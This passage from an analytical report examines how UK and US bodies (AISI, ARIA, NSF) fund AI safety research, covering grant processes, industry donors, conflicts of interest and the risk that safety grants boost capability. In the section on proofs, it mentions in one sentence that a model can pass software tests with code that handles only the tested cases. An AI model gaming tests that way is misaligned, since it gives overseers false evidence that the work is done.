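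The winning projects include AI risk training for union workers, oversight of language models in clinics, and a way to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. AISI promised a second phase with larger grants, and one of its main tests of the first phase's success was whether it found promising subjects for them. In mid-2025 its grants page still listed only the original twenty projects. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* puts the total set aside at £8.5 million, which leaves £4.5 million for later phases.

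The UK government linked the Challenge Fund to economic growth when announcing it. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promised in its headline to "ramp up public trust and adoption", and repeated in the text that safer AI would increase use and boost the economy. The minister responsible for AI also described the fund as a way to remove barriers to adoption. But the four research problems in the call were about security and safety, including misuse and human oversight. Assessors were to judge proposals on their likely impact and favour work that would not happen without the grant.

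According to AISI's *Grants*, researchers first sent a short expression of interest, and AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor" from its staff to help improve the full proposal. This probably made the proposals more useful to AISI, but it also gave the institute influence over the questions and the answers. A researcher who thought AISI's tests were badly designed might have hesitated to propose a study of them. AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners, so outsiders can't compare the projects with the promises about trust and adoption. No one seems to have measured whether the fund affected either.

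The Alignment Project is the biggest of the three, and it opened with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced in February 2026 that new partners had brought the total to £27 million. Its funders include:

- AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services;
- public bodies: AISI, ARIA, UKRI, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes;
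- charities and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Not all of the money passes through AISI, since Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that the Canadian safety institute's research programme funded two of its researchers' projects.

AISI assessed every application and shortlisted 101, then worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the final versions. Ministers again presented the work as a route to adoption. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". In *How to apply*, AISI asks more narrowly for ways to reduce the safety and security risks of misaligned AI. As with the Challenge Fund,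 the growth argument helped to promote the scheme but had little visible effect on the research brief.

### An American programme with a philanthropic partner

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, tried a smaller version of this arrangement. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for AI systems whose safety could be established with high confidence. NSF's partners were the Good Ventures foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that treats advanced AI as a potential danger.

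In June 2024 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 safety research projects (Cooper, 2024), or about $1 million each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If all of that went to these projects, private donors paid nearly half the cost. The donors could use NSF's system for choosing and managing research, and NSF got money for a subject it might otherwise have funded less.

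NSF now lists the programme as archived. The reason is unclear, and the programme may have ended as planned, since the call had only two deadlines. But such a partnership is easy to end, because both partners must agree to another round. A public agency that relies on a donor for half of its safety programme's money may find it hard to continue the programme alone.

### Speed and staying power

ARIA decided to cancel the £18 million award after a few conversations. The Challenge Fund aimed to decide on each application within about ten weeks, but AISI changed the process after three months because potential applicants wanted it to be clearer and faster. The Alignment Project made its first awards less than seven months after launch. NSF announced its 11 projects sixteen months after publishing the call.

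These differences seem to depend more on procedure than on whether the funder's main purpose is safety or innovation. A funder can move quickly if it lets a few people decide, while consulting 150 reviewers takes longer but makes it less likely to miss a flaw that its own staff don't know enough to see. Speed matters more in this field than in most, because a three-year project may address a weakness that newer models no longer have.

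None of the programmes offers lasting funding. Safeguarded AI has an end date, and Ammann has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. The British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026. By August, applications had closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. This may have been partly because AISI's parent department was abolished that July.

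Temporary grants suit research with a natural end, such as a proof or a new training method, but not the continuous testing of frontier models. A four-year programme at an innovation agency is therefore a poor substitute for AISI's core budget, which the government has planned until 2030. A statute does not secure a programme's funding either. The law behind ARIA protects the agency but not any particular programme, so ARIA's leaders could have ended Safeguarded AI altogether as easily as they cancelled part of it.

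### Independence from the institute and from companies

An innovation agency can fund ideas that a safety institute would reject. ARIA's programme directors don't need AISI's approval, and they have funded work on mathematical proof, while AISI emphasises testing. If AISI is wrong about which research matters, some public money will have gone to other approaches. With a single national safety budget, one committee's mistake could affect the whole field.

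ARIA is independent of AISI but still has ties to the AI industry, as its chair's plan to join Anthropic showed. The Alignment Project has closer financial ties to the companies, because OpenAI contributes to it and AISI, which runs it, also tests OpenAI's models. As with the credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab, the money does not go to AISI's testers. OpenAI's Mia Glaese also gave a reasonable argument for contributing, which is that independent teams need to try different approaches. The greater danger is that fund managers who hope for another company donation may choose research on better training methods over research that supports stricter rules.

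The small number of leading safety researchers also creates conflicts of interest. AISI's expert advisers on the project's research focus include Yoshua Bengio and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. One of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. There is no evidence that he took part in that decision, and reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals. LawZero is working on an AI system designed to be safe from the outset, which is well within the fund's purpose. But to avoid suspicion about its grants, an institute should publish who withdrew from which decisions.

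### When safety money improves capability

Safety research is hard to tell apart from work on general capability, so an innovation agency might fund capability under the name of safety. ARIA's record on this is mixed. It funds only work that is unlikely to happen without it, and Dalrymple stopped the £18 million award when he concluded that companies would soon develop the machine-learning abilities he wanted. A funder without that rule might have kept paying for them.

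However, the expanded toolkit could make frontier models more capable. ARIA will release it as open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use it to train their models to reason formally. Proofs are good training material because they are hard to cheat on. A model can pass software tests with code that handles only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple calls the result a "win-win", since better models would also make the tools more useful.

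That is true if the main effect is safer software. But a model that gets better at proofs may also get better at programming in general, and perhaps at finding flaws to exploit. ARIA had required strict security from whichever non-profit won the machine-learning award, but it can't impose the same security on users of an open toolkit. The extra risk may still be small, because companies were already training models on formal proofs before ARIA changed its plan.

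AISI's grants have the same problem. One Alignment Project grant funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University to study a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They hope developers could use it to steer a model towards safer behaviour. The project will also test whether a related change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, companies will have a commercial reason to adopt the method whether or not it makes their models safer.

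The Systemic Safety Grants carry less of this risk because most of the projects study people and institutions. Teaching union members about AI risks, for example, does not make a model more powerful. NSF tried to address the problem by stating in its description of the field that safety takes more than better accuracy, efficiency and scale. A funder could make that principle a condition of funding by asking each team to report at the end how its method affected both a model's general performance and its safety.
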